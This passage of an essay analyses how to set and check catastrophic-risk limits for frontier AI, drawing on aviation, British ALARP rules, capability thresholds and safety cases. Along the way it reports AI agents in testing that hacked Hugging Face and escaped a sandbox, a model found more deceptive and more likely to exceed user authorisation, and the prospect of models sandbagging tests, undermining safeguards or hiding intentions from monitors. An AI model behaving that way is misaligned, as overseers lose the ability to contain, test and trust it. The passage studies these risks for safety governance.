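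People can know some very small probabilities reliably, such as the odds of winning a lottery, but a lottery is simple and designed so that its odds can be calculated. The argument could also be mistaken, but even if we gave it only a 10% chance of being right, a calculated risk of 10⁻¹² would still rise to about 10⁻⁷.

A very low limit can still be useful as a design target. Confirming aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour would take three billion hours without a failure, or 300 years for a fleet that flies ten million hours a year. Engineers can nevertheless calculate whether a design meets the limit, because they understand the parts and how they fail. A design that doesn't meet it needs more backup systems or better parts.

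If 10⁻¹² is a limit on the true probability, nobody should go ahead based on a single calculation, however small the result. The true risk may be far lower than anyone can show, as Kent said of the collider bounds. But a developer whose only argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed can't show that it meets a limit of either 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹², so choosing between them wouldn't change the decision. A regulator would achieve more by asking for a second, independent argument.

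### How an unsafe system can pass

An assessment that leaves out a type of accident will understate the risk, and people usually discover the omission when such an accident happens. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that developers shouldn't rely only on sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment) to contain highly capable models. Any earlier risk estimate that treated isolation as reliable was too low.

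Small accidents can expose such gaps before a large one does. If a risk model predicts one escape from a test environment per century and two happen in a year, something is wrong with the model. This comparison requires good records, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports, which favour incidents that attracted public attention.

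Dividing a hazard into parts can also hide the total risk. Suppose the limit is 10⁻⁸ a year and a developer identifies 20 separate ways its model could cause a disaster, each with a frequency of 5×10⁻⁹ a year. Each is below the limit, but together they come to 10⁻⁷ a year, ten times the limit. A report that gives many verdicts but no total is a warning sign. Developers' frameworks mostly judge each risk separately and seldom explain how to combine them.

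A shifting baseline lets risk grow a little at a time. Developers compare new models with human experts, the world at some earlier date, their own previous model or a competitor's. If each release is allowed to add 10% to the previous release's risk, ten releases can multiply the risk by 2.6 and twenty by 6.7, even though each one meets the limit. Comparing each model with the world at a fixed date, before any such models existed, would reveal the increase.

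French railways avoid this problem by requiring a new system to be at least as safe overall as the equivalent existing one. A similar comparison seems to have helped stop an AI release in September 2026. In an interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's head of safety systems said that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and more likely to exceed what users had authorised. OpenAI withheld the new model without publishing any probability of disaster. But such a comparison protects people only if the existing system is safe enough.

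Analysts can also adjust an estimate until it meets the limit. They may do this without dishonesty, by rechecking their assumptions when the first result fails and stopping when it passes. Results just under the limit, or assumptions that change in only one direction, are reasons for suspicion. Some people in the offshore industry worry that fixed criteria encourage analysts to aim for a pass instead of looking for the safest design. In Norway, operators also choose their own criteria, so they could adjust the limit as well as the estimate.

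One remedy is to have one team estimate the risk and another try to prove that the system is dangerous. Another is to add a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that people learn to bypass. The EU's Code of Practice requires such a margin. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that companies often leave it out.

### Spending until the cost is grossly disproportionate

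Britain's ALARP test is whether the operator could reasonably do more to reduce the risk, which is often easier to judge than whether the risk is below a limit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for chemical sites and since withdrawn, reduces the test to two questions for the operator: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" The operator can answer the first without any probabilities.

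The second may require a calculation. In HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, inspectors divide the cost of a safety measure by the number of deaths it would prevent, then divide the result by the value of preventing one death, about £1 million, to get the proportion factor. Near the broadly acceptable region, an operator can't reject a measure unless the factor is above 1, and possibly above 2. At the boundary of the intolerable region, the factor has to be at least 10.

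Suppose a measure would reduce a chemical plant's expected deaths by 0.005 a year for 20 years, preventing 0.1 deaths, and this benefit is valued at £100,000. If the plant's risk were near the bottom of the tolerable region, the operator would have to adopt the measure if it cost up to £100,000, or perhaps £200,000. If the risk were near the top, the operator would have to adopt it even at a cost of £1 million, and possibly more.

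HSE accepts that estimates of frequency may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Many decisions would be the same despite an error that large. In the forecasts of human-caused epidemics, safeguards reduced the yearly risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. With at least 100,000 deaths per epidemic, that would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year. At a disproportion factor of 10, the safeguards would be worth £8.5 billion a year, or £850 million if the forecasters had overestimated the benefit tenfold. Even with the safeguards, AI would add 0.1% a year to the risk of such an epidemic. That is five times HSE's criterion, so under British rules cost would not be a valid reason to leave the risk at that level.

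The test gives less guidance about extinction. At a factor of 10, a safeguard that costs £100 million a year is required if it prevents ten expected deaths a year, which means reducing the yearly probability of extinction by 1.2×10⁻⁹. Nobody can tell whether a safeguard does that, so a cautious regulator could demand almost any measure, and a developer could deny that any given one was worth the money.

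HSE expects operators to adopt measures that appear reasonable when there is good evidence or a plausible explanation of how serious harm could happen, and the science is too uncertain to rule those measures out on cost. Operators must also follow established good practice as a minimum. Little good practice in AI is old enough to have a record, but developers can at least compare their measures with each other's. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the activity it monitors. A competitor without such monitoring could reasonably have to explain why 20% more computing was too much.

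### Capability thresholds

Developers can avoid estimating a probability at the time of release by deriving a capability threshold from a risk threshold in advance. Suppose a regulator allows a model to add 10⁻⁴ a year to the probability of an epidemic that kills a million people. Suppose also that ten people a year would try to start one with the model's help, and that one successful virus in ten would cause an epidemic that large. The model must then raise each person's chance of making the virus by no more than one in 10,000. (All these numbers are invented.)

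That threshold is hard to test. If nobody could make the virus without AI, and none of the 150 novices in a trial made it with AI, the upper bound on their success rate would still be 2%, which is 200 times the threshold. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take a trial of 30,000 novices in which nobody succeeded. A trial of ordinary size can therefore show that a model is too dangerous, but not that it is safe enough. Developers need to set their thresholds at easier tasks that a model would master earlier, and to stop and reconsider when it does.

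OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 has two such thresholds. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one at the Critical level could create new routes. Under the framework, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and at the Critical level it also requires safeguards during development. The framework doesn't put a number on "sufficiently minimized", so judging whether the safeguards are enough still involves the kind of estimate that the threshold was supposed to replace.

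*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) requires a danger to be measurable, among other conditions, before OpenAI tracks it. OpenAI put deliberate underperformance in tests and the undermining of safeguards in a separate research category because these dangers did not yet meet its conditions. This is understandable, since a threshold that nobody can test is useless, but a model that hides its abilities could make the measurements of every other danger unreliable.

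Capability thresholds can still lead a developer to stop work when a disputed probability might not. In August 2026, OpenAI decided that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It then paused many training and testing jobs until it could move them to more secure systems.

### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A developer states a claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Some researchers want the main claim to be that the probability of a catastrophe during deployment is below a set threshold. The few developers that have started to use safety cases mostly apply them to particular dangers.

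Unlike a bare number, a safety case lets critics see which step they disagree with. But it is still an argument, so Ord and colleagues' point applies to it too. If a safety case puts the risk at 10⁻⁹ but has a one in 100 chance of a serious flaw, the chance of a flaw matters much more than the estimate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* adds that safety cases suit mature technologies and may create false confidence where the dangers are numerous or poorly understood.

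In September 2026 OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power because of the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability. The guidelines it published at the time covered only reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and not the use of finished models. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to release.

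OpenAI also relies on four layers of protection, so that if one fails, the others can still prevent harm. If each layer missed one dangerous action in 100 and the failures were independent, only one in 100 million would get past all four. But if one dangerous action in 10,000 exploited a weakness that all the layers shared, the combined failure rate would be 10,000 times higher. OpenAI says that monitoring works better when a model writes down its intentions. A model that stopped doing so could become harder both to monitor and to test for alignment.

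### No deployment without proof

The strictest alternative is to ban a system until its developer proves that it meets the limit. This puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, who has the best access to the evidence and the most to gain from release. But if the limit is 10⁻⁸ a year, testing could never prove that a system meets it, so the ban would be permanent unless the regulator accepted some other kind of argument. A permanent ban would also mean the deaths of any people whom AI could have saved.

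A regulator could ask for more evidence at each stage instead of complete proof at the end. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed a version of this. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a set capability limit. For the first limit, they would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the models. The proposal leaves open who would enforce this.

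OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code. A developer could therefore dispute whether it had reached the limit.

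OpenAI already applies a small-scale version of the rule to its own work. Staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely serious security violation is false. In August 2026, the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment", but it didn't say how much would be enough. In Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, the company calls for international standards with shared definitions of high-quality evidence, which would make such decisions easier for outsiders to check.

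### Ratings in words

Many risk assessments describe risk in words instead of giving a probability. The EU's Code of Practice lets developers describe a risk as "moderate" or "critical", or combine an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact, though it also allows numerical ranges.

When the evidence is poor, words have an advantage over a figure such as 3.2×10⁻⁷, which suggests a precision that nobody has. But readers can't compare a word with a limit. If a developer described the risk of extinction as "low" in a system card, the document that reports its tests of a new model, it might mean one in 100 a year or one in a million. Those are 82 million and 8,200 expected deaths a year, and both are far above the extended British line.

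Ratings in words also can't be added up. Ten "low" risks might make a low total or a high one, depending on what "low" means. A developer could keep the word and publish the probability range it stands for. If "low" meant less than one in 10,000 a year, readers would know that ten such risks came to less than one in 1,000 a year, and could compare that total with whichever limit they preferred.
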